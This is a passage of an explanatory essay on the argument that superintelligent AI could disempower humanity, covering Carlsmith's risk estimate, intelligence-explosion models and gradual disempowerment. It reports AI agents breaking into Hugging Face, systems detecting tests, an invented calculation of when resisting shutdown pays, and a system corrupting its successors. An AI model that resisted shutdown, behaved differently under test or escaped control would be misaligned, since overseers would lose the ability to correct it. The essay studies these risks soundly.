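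Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. A taste for sugar once helped people find energy, but people now make calorie-free sweeteners, and they also use contraception. Neither would have been easy to predict from the goal of passing on genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's final preferences to be just as remote from its training, and very unlikely to leave room for humans. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

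The evolutionary comparison supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody foresaw, but it gives less support to the claim of near-certainty. Developers can, to some extent, look ahead, test a system in unfamiliar situations and correct a drive that is going wrong, none of which evolution could do. Carlsmith also points out that a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it will actually meet, which is easier than being safe in every conceivable situation, and its operators may be able to restrict which situations it meets.

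Rendall and colleagues report, however, that the most advanced AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A good test result may therefore show only how a system behaves when it detects a test.

More cautious reviewers take a position between that of Yudkowsky and Soares and that of their critics. Rendall and colleagues, citing the philosopher Adam Bales's article "AI takeover and human disempowerment" (2025), call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the evidence for each step of the argument and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That was a fair summary in 2023, when much of the evidence came from thought experiments and small demonstrations.

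A much larger example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. Rendall and colleagues cite both as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

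The incident supports premise 3, since OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company. It also gives some support to premise 4, if the agents broke in as a means of earning reward. It is not evidence that they wanted lasting power, or wanted anything once the test was over. People discovered and contained the attack, but the agents were far from superintelligent, so this is little evidence for or against premise 5. It doesn't show whether people could contain an agent able to avoid discovery.

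### Whether a superintelligence would be moral

Premise 3 would matter less if great intelligence brought good values with it. Some philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that a superintelligence would work out what is right and then do it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more technical version of this objection in a 2022 paper, one of the few scholarly attacks on the argument as a whole. They say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Premise 2 requires a general ability to think about anything, including which goals are worth having, while Premise 3 requires a narrower skill at achieving whatever goal one has. A machine with the first kind of intelligence might reconsider a foolish goal, and a machine with only the second might not be able to take over the world.

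Leonard Dung, one of Rendall's co-authors, replied to claims of this sort in "Is superintelligence necessarily moral?" (2024). He considers two reasons to think a superintelligence must be moral. The first is that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other. The second is that there are moral facts for a superintelligence to discover, and that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Dung thinks neither reason rules out a superintelligence with bad goals, and that current AI research gives further reason to think one is possible.

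Carlsmith's example of suicide chess, in which a player tries to lose, supports the same conclusion. A program built to play it doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good" and "right". Similarly, a machine could predict every moral judgement a wise person would make and treat those judgements only as facts about people. It could also examine its own goals and find nothing wrong with them, because it would judge them by those same goals.

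Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs a machine able to think about nearly everything, but they also need the claim that thinking about a goal tends to improve it. Reflection does sometimes make people kinder, but people start with human feelings, and plenty of intelligent people have committed atrocities after thinking hard about their aims. A superintelligence might well turn out to be moral, but its intelligence would not guarantee that.

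### From goals to power

Premise 4, called instrumental convergence, comes from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Whether a machine's goal is to cure cancer, make money or calculate digits of pi, it will usually do better with more resources and fail if someone switches it off. This is true even if it doesn't value power or survival for their own sake.

Having a reason to do something is not the same as having a good enough reason. Nearly everyone would find more money useful, but few people rob banks. Whether resistance pays depends on the chance that it works. As an invented example, suppose a machine has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running. If it accepts being shut down, the chance is 10%, because people might finish the job themselves. If it resists and fails, people will undo its work and the chance is zero. If *q* is its chance of resisting successfully,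 resistance serves its goal better when

0.9 × *q* > 0.1

or when *q* is more than about 11%. A weak system with a 1% chance of success does best by switching off quietly. A far more capable system with the same goal does best by resisting. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore poor evidence about strong ones, even if nothing about their goals has changed.

The example assumes a goal that takes time to achieve. A system whose only goal was to answer the current question would gain almost nothing by surviving until next year, and would have little reason to deceive anyone about its aims. Carlsmith thinks this sort of deception requires a fairly specific pattern of incentives, and he is unsure how common it would be. Developers might also manage to build a system that values human correction for its own sake.

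But customers want machines that can pursue long projects, and machines with long-term goals can earn more for their owners. Nielsen expects companies to give AI systems more independence for this reason, whether the product is a personal assistant or a military robot. Cappelen and colleagues add that firms will want AI workers that promote the firm's success, and that firms are often in conflict with other people. A machine might then harm everyone else without being misaligned with its owners' goals, and a conflict between humans in which one side had a superintelligence could disempower most of humanity.

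### Whether humans could take control back

The obvious objection to premise 5 is that people could switch the machine off. Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into important systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. Nielsen argues that people would find it hard to switch off even Facebook or X if they decided that the platforms did more harm than good, because society depends on them and powerful interests defend them. He also doubts that people will refuse to hand over power, since they already let guided missiles and trading algorithms act on their own.

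He takes more seriously the suggestion that laws and institutions could control a superintelligence, as they control other powerful actors. But they would have to keep pace with its abilities, which he expects to be enormously difficult.

Carlsmith doesn't think failure is inevitable. Before any system could disempower everyone, weaker ones would probably steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and humans might contain each of these failures. Governments could then pass laws, companies could recall products, and a frightening enough incident might lead to a worldwide ban. People have held back from useful technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in several countries, and ethical objections have so far stopped human cloning.

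This process could break down if systems improved too quickly for people to learn from their failures. It could also break down slowly. A misaligned system might behave well for years after its release because open resistance was not yet worth the risk. Careful developers might lose business to careless ones if safety made their systems slower or more expensive. Humans might end up sharing power with machines they could neither trust nor remove, though Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last.

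Bales's article distinguishes between AI systems gaining power and humans losing it, which people often treat as the same thing. An AI that manages a hospital has gained some power, but the patients may have more control over their lives than before. For premise 5 to hold, the machines' gains must reduce human power, and humans must be unable to reverse them. Premise 5 is probably the least certain of the five, because it depends on how people respond as well as on what the machine can do.

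### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report puts numbers on a version of the argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

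| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
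| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The 65% for the first premise is mostly his own forecast of AI progress. He puts the second at 80% because many tasks seem to need planning, though collections of specialised systems might do them instead. The third is as low as 40% because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release, and developers have reasons to avoid disasters. He gives the fourth 65% because, if the third is true, careless developers will probably use such systems anyway and put pressure on others to follow.

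The fifth premise drops back to 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the disempowerment of everyone. The 5% doubt about the last premise covers the possibility that machines would create a good future even after taking power without permission. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but only if people chose to do so and understood the choice.

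He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He had probably become more pessimistic about some of the later premises as well as more confident in AI progress, because setting each of the first two premises to 100% only raises the product to 9.9%.

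### The dispute over multiplying stages

Yudkowsky had already described a mistake that is easy to make with arguments of this form, which he called the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so the more premises an argument has, the less likely its conclusion seems. Six premises at 80% each make the conclusion 26% likely. If someone splits each premise in two and still assigns 80% to every part, that falls to 7%, although the argument hasn't changed.

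Carlsmith knew of the problem and checked for it by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this is only a partial check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warns of the opposite problem, that a single overall guess can hide how many separate things would have to go wrong.

A subtler mistake is to average each premise's probability separately, then multiply the averages, when the premises share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that alignment is a hard problem. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 40% and 10% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, which are his figures, and multiplying them gives about 10%. But the true chance that all three hold is 44% if alignment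 is hard and 0.4% if it is easy, which averages 22%. With the other three premises unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is then 11% instead of 5%.

Carlsmith meant each figure to assume that the earlier premises were true, and someone who did this perfectly would avoid the mistake. They would infer from the third premise that alignment was probably hard, and raise their figures for the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of imagining this as a possible bias in his own estimate. This seems the most serious of the technical objections, because correcting the mistake could double the result even if everyone agreed about each premise taken by itself.

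Other critics objected to the argument's structure. Soares thought it more natural to see many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough, than a single route on which every step had to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint, that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. The second framing makes safety the outcome that needs several steps, and may lead readers to give higher estimates of the risk. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter observed that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very high to the commenter.

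The AI researcher Rohin Shah arrived at a lower estimate than Carlsmith. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He was more hopeful that people would find remedies, but he called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. All of these figures are best read that way. The calculation is more useful for showing where two people disagree than for its final number.

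### Four ways the argument could fail

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They look ahead a few thousand years and consider four main "survival stories":

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
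- In oversight, some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Under either plateau, a superintelligence of the kind described in premise 2 never appears. Alignment would make premise 3 or 4 false, and oversight would make premise 5 false.

The paper raises problems for all four. Language models may stop improving for lack of human data, but that would matter only for decades, and a technical plateau has to last for millennia. A ban requires governments to agree on the danger and then avoid a race, even though each would gain by cheating. An accident might persuade them. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and no country has banned them, and no lesson from an accident has shaped technology for a thousand years.

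The paper suggests that if a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, people may see no need for a ban, and a stronger system might destroy humanity in 2040. It doesn't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, but it does say that safety advocates should prepare to use the accidents that happen anyway as arguments for a ban.

A superintelligence that was indifferent to people could still harm them if it needed energy or materials that they also wanted. Humanity could survive alongside an unaligned system that cared only about mathematics and did not compete for these resources, or one that left for another planet. But if it left, the companies that built it would start work on another that would stay and make money.

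Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. For humanity to have a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the yearly chance of a fatal failure would have to stay below about 1 in 28,000. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to occasionally outpace the safeguards, and one such period might be fatal. This is a strong objection to relying on oversight for ever, but a weaker one to using it for a few decades, during which people might find a better solution.

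The chance of destruction is the chance that all four stories fail. The authors calculate it for several imaginary people, each of whom estimates the chance of every story on the assumption that the ones before it have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
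| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues infer that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident in at least some of the stories. The arithmetic is correct, but the input probabilities are only illustrative, and the result again depends on how one divides the possibilities into stories. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

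Cappelen and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity would survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary in the same journal, welcomes this and recommends that decision-makers start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity. That assumption may be sensible for planning, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. The argument that AI would destroy humanity still rests on the claim that machines and humans would come into conflict, and Cappelen and colleagues are more modest in replying to critics of that claim. They say only that it is not clear that humans could deter AIs far more powerful than themselves.

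Cappelen and colleagues also define survival generously. Their definition rules out extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices in their own lives. It allows AI systems to take over the government of the world, provided that people remain free in their private lives. All five premises of the argument could therefore be true in a future that they count as survival. People might live well under such a government, perhaps better than they do now, but they would have lost their say over humanity's future.

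## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

People might learn from the failures of weak AI systems before strong ones arrive, but only if enough time separates the two. In Urban's story, the engineers have almost no time to learn because their AI, Turry, becomes superintelligent before they notice. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, could also make the gap short in reality. The arrival of superintelligence would have a date, like an asteroid impact, if the change took a few months, but it would be more like the rise of farming if the change took several centuries.

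### From Good to Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

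That conclusion requires a further assumption. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10% better, the successor builds one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but would never be more than about 21% better than the first.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in his 2010 article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can therefore build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine by the same measure. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. Two years later he was mildly disappointed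 that none of his 27 commentators had focused on it.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish how long each step takes, so fifty steps could take a year or a thousand years.

### The arithmetic of doublings

Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. All of them together, however many there are, take

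12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so capability passes every finite level within five years. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, the total time has no limit, and growth gradually slows.

| Length of each doubling | Growth after 2 years | Growth after 5 years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the last | 4.9-fold | No finite limit | 54 months |
| Same as the last | 4-fold | 32-fold | 120 months |
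| 1.1 times the last | 3.8-fold | About 19-fold | 191 months |

Even slowing growth would be fast if it produced a 19-fold increase in five years. The three cases are also hard to tell apart at first, because they differ by less than a third after two years and measures of AI capability are rough.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985. If AI did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling in speed would also make the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord (2026) discusses this series in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. The infinity is a sign that the model must stop matching reality before the four years are over.

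Ord's main contribution is to ask how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build, which he calls the generation time. For capability to become infinite by a fixed date, infinitely many improvements have to happen before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never add up to more than two years, but loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on eventually exceed any total.

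Doubling time can fall even when generation time, the length of each loop, stays the same. If every loop took a month but the gains grew from 2-fold to 4-fold to 16-fold, the doubling time would fall towards zero. Capability would grow faster than any ordinary exponential but would always be finite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than the kind that becomes infinite, because most real loops have a minimum length. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Training a leading AI system takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

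If each doubling in the first series above is one trip round the loop, and no trip can take less than three months, the first seven doublings still take about 47 months. After that, capability doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year, and by the end of the fifth year it is about 2,000 times its starting level instead of infinite.

Capability may also have a ceiling. Ord lists several possibilities, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a shortage of training data, and the energy of a single star. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate once the research loop can't get any shorter, and level off near some ceiling. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence, so an intelligence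 explosion could end before it produced anything with the powers that writers attribute to superintelligence.

A much weaker effect could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. Laws, safety research and public debate would not automatically speed up to match.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, identified three parts of AI development that could feed back on themselves. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

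| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new systems: months | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | About 80% | 10^5, using energy on Earth |

The chance of acceleration rises to about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough. The estimates apply only once AI has taken over the relevant work, and they leave out war and regulation, so the overall chance is lower.

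A feedback loop in research accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output, because each gain then produces the next one more quickly. For software, the central estimate is that each doubling of effort gives 1.2 doublings of output. The plausible range is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both an explosion and a gradual slowdown, so about the most anyone could claim is an even chance of an explosion.

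The time needed to train and test a system would probably slow software improvement long before it got near any physical limit. A trillionfold improvement is about forty doublings. In the series where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the fortieth would have to take about an hour and a half.

Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology speeds up chip-making. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the other feedback loops start later. In the gradual one, nothing accelerates until AI has automated all three feedback loops. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 but eventually becomes extremely fast.

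None of the three resembles the takeoff in "minutes, hours, or days" that Bostrom described in 2014. Davidson and colleagues think such a takeoff is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training takes months. This makes the literal version of Urban's tripwire, in which the engineers go home on a normal day and never get another chance, less plausible. But a change that takes a few months would still be sudden for a legislature.

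### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues think this article and the blogger Tom Reed's "The Goodhart singularity" (2026) may be the strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion.

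Thorstad first argues that the hypothesis requires so much growth that it needs very strong evidence, and that projecting a recent trend isn't enough. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The trend did not continue, and the real figure is a little over 8 billion.

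Research also tends to get harder over time because people make the easy discoveries first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry spent far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would affect machine researchers too.

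His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instant and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. His fourth is that physical resources are limited. Factories need materials and energy, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains at best.

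Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, a comparison between the computer pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis with hardly any support.

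### Replies to Thorstad

The best reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Ord sets out a standard economic model of research, which in simplified form is

rate of improvement = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* is the efficiency of AI software. A positive β means that each discovery makes the next one harder. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. As an invented example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. If the researchers are a fixed number of humans, the exponent on *A* is 0.5. Any exponent below 1 means that the percentage growth rate falls over time.

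If AI systems do the research, *L* is no longer fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, or 1.3. The problems are just as hard as before, but the growth rate now rises because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion already allow for diminishing returns, so his second reason can't refute them without estimates of λ and β.

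Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which need not involve more intelligent systems. Such an explosion could produce billions of researchers of about human ability. None of them would be a superintelligence, but Cappelen and colleagues' warning about large numbers of human-level AIs would apply.

The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves its odds by about 78% a year. Its progress is linear when measured in rating points but exponential when measured in odds. Ord argues more generally that nobody knows which scale is the natural one for intelligence. That weakens Thorstad's claim of slow growth and, equally, any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially.

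Thorstad may also ask for more than the tripwire claim needs. Commenters on *Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that condenses his article, debated why growth would have to be "sustained". One thought a few days of growth might be enough, because the break in history comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents. The reply was that a short burst would be like world population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The answer depends on how far ahead of humans a machine must be to take control, which nobody knows.

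Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. But he also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and AI researchers do not treat it that way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about a related argument, that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that this was broadly correct, almost unchanged since 2016. Across all the survey's questions on the subject, the median respondent did not quite expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

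### The measurements of 2026

METR measures AI progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" and Anthropic's "When AI builds itself", both from the following months, put the doubling time at about four months.

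This looks like acceleration, but METR's tasks are now too short to track it. The longest take a person about 16 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said any higher figure would be unreliable. Ord has a more basic objection to using horizons as evidence of an explosion, because they work rather like an engineer's "mean time between failures". A system that stopped making mistakes on this kind of task would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be slow to learn or lack originality.

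The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Epoch's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one increase in speed followed by roughly steady progress. A self-reinforcing explosion should make the line bend upwards, although whether it bends depends on the scale, as in chess.

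In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. Despite this increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The two findings are compatible, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps explain why. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is simplified, because the parts of a research project overlap, but it shows how a large change in who does the research can have a small effect on its speed.

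*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of all its links, such as the effect of better software on capability and the effect of capability on further research, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Human judgement, computing power for experiments and good data could each become that weak link.

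Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since AI coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow roughly 4-fold at 15% and 2.4-fold at 9%. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, but that the figure has been rising and could reach the threshold soon. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it relies partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

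*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of AI progress isn't enough to determine whether the change would be sudden. Its test for an explosion is whether a small improvement leads to a larger one, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Companies can speed up progress by buying more chips or hiring more people without changing whether improvements grow in this way. Fast growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of an explosion.

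Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without assuming a particular formula for growth, because growth can later speed up or slow down. Thorstad used the same reasoning against Chalmers's example of Turing, and it also applies to the 9%. The measurements are fair evidence that no explosion was happening in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

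An explosion might also be confined to some abilities. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate endless changes to itself, but only an independent test can show which are improvements. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has such a test, because the rules determine who won. If the system also has to improve its own standards of success, it may drift towards whatever it finds easy to score well on. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow progress on AI research tasks from broad progress on economically important work. If this is right, AI could quickly become superhuman at mathematics and programming while its political judgement improved slowly, and its effects would depend more on what people let it do.

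### Losing control without an explosion

A slow arrival would give societies time to adapt, but they could still lose control. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a series of "grand challenges", such as new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, each requiring decisions that are hard to reverse. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, they expect something like a century's progress in a decade once AI can really replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop. In that case there might be a dozen smaller thresholds rather than a single tripwire.

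In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea survives only if people repeat it. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

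The losses could also reinforce one another. People whose work had lost its value would have less money and less bargaining power, which would make it harder for them to win political fights to protect their incomes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could more easily ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. A company or country that kept humans in charge might lose to rivals that didn't. Nobody would have to intend the result, and most of the steps would look sensible to those who took them.

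Critics can reasonably object that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to understand what was happening and defend their interests. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence in many democracies. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, a small group of humans might gain control, rather than humanity losing it altogether. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners depend on the goodwill of people whose work is still needed, and that votes and property are only as secure as the institutions that protect them. Most of the argument rests on this kind of analogy, and nobody has yet measured the loss of influence it describes. But it does show that a society could be disempowered even if every AI system in it stayed obedient.

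The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk". A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe, typically a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security failures and the erosion of political and economic institutions. These harms wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. If Kasirzadeh is right, present harms may themselves lead to catastrophe, so Acemoglu's call to focus on them instead of on distant catastrophe is partly a false choice.

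### Whether a slow change can be a threshold event

A loss of control that took 25 years would fit within one generation and so meet the date condition, while one that took 200 years would not. Most writers who call AI's effects gradual have decades in mind, so what they describe could still be a threshold event, though it is less likely to involve a tripwire. In Kulveit and Douglas's account, two countries with the same AI could end up in different positions because only one had protected its citizens' power, so no level of technology would set off the loss by itself.

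In Kasirzadeh's account, the final shock happens at a definite time, but it might not be the threshold event. It is the threshold event if the society still had a good chance of repairing itself. If the society was already almost certain to collapse sooner or later, the better futures were lost before the shock, just as the tyranny in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example had ruled out a better future for humanity long before the supervolcano.

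It can be impossible to name the year in which a loss of control becomes permanent. In an invented example, people begin with full control, and their chance of ever regaining what they have lost falls by a tenth of its value each year. That chance drops below 50% in the seventh year, below 10% in the 22nd and below 1% in the 44th. The year in which the loss counts as permanent depends on which cutoff is used, and nothing special happens in any of these years. Requiring a threshold event to have a date therefore works well for takeovers but poorly for steady declines, where the date can depend on an arbitrary choice.

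Some points of no return in nature pass unnoticed. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for species that are still alive but bound to die out because they have already lost too much habitat. The last individuals may live for decades after extinction becomes inevitable.

Something similar could happen with AI. Ord mentions that a single misaligned system that helped build its successors might deliberately corrupt all of them. The company's products could keep working well for years, and the public might notice nothing until the systems were too powerful to replace. The decisive event would then be the routine approval of a training run.

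Such a case is a problem for anyone who judges permanence by a forecast. If the company's records contained signs of the corruption that nobody read, a careful forecaster could have seen the danger, and the approval counts as a threshold event that people missed. If there were no signs, a reasonable forecaster would have been optimistic, and only judging by objective chances, the alternative that Greaves considers, would give the right answer.

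## Whether extinction and permanent safety are the only lasting outcomes

Urban's essay on Wait But Why describes a balance beam with extinction on one side and permanent safety on the other. He takes both from Bostrom, whose own version covers a much longer period and has more than two outcomes.

### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted humanity's possible futures into four families:

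- In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
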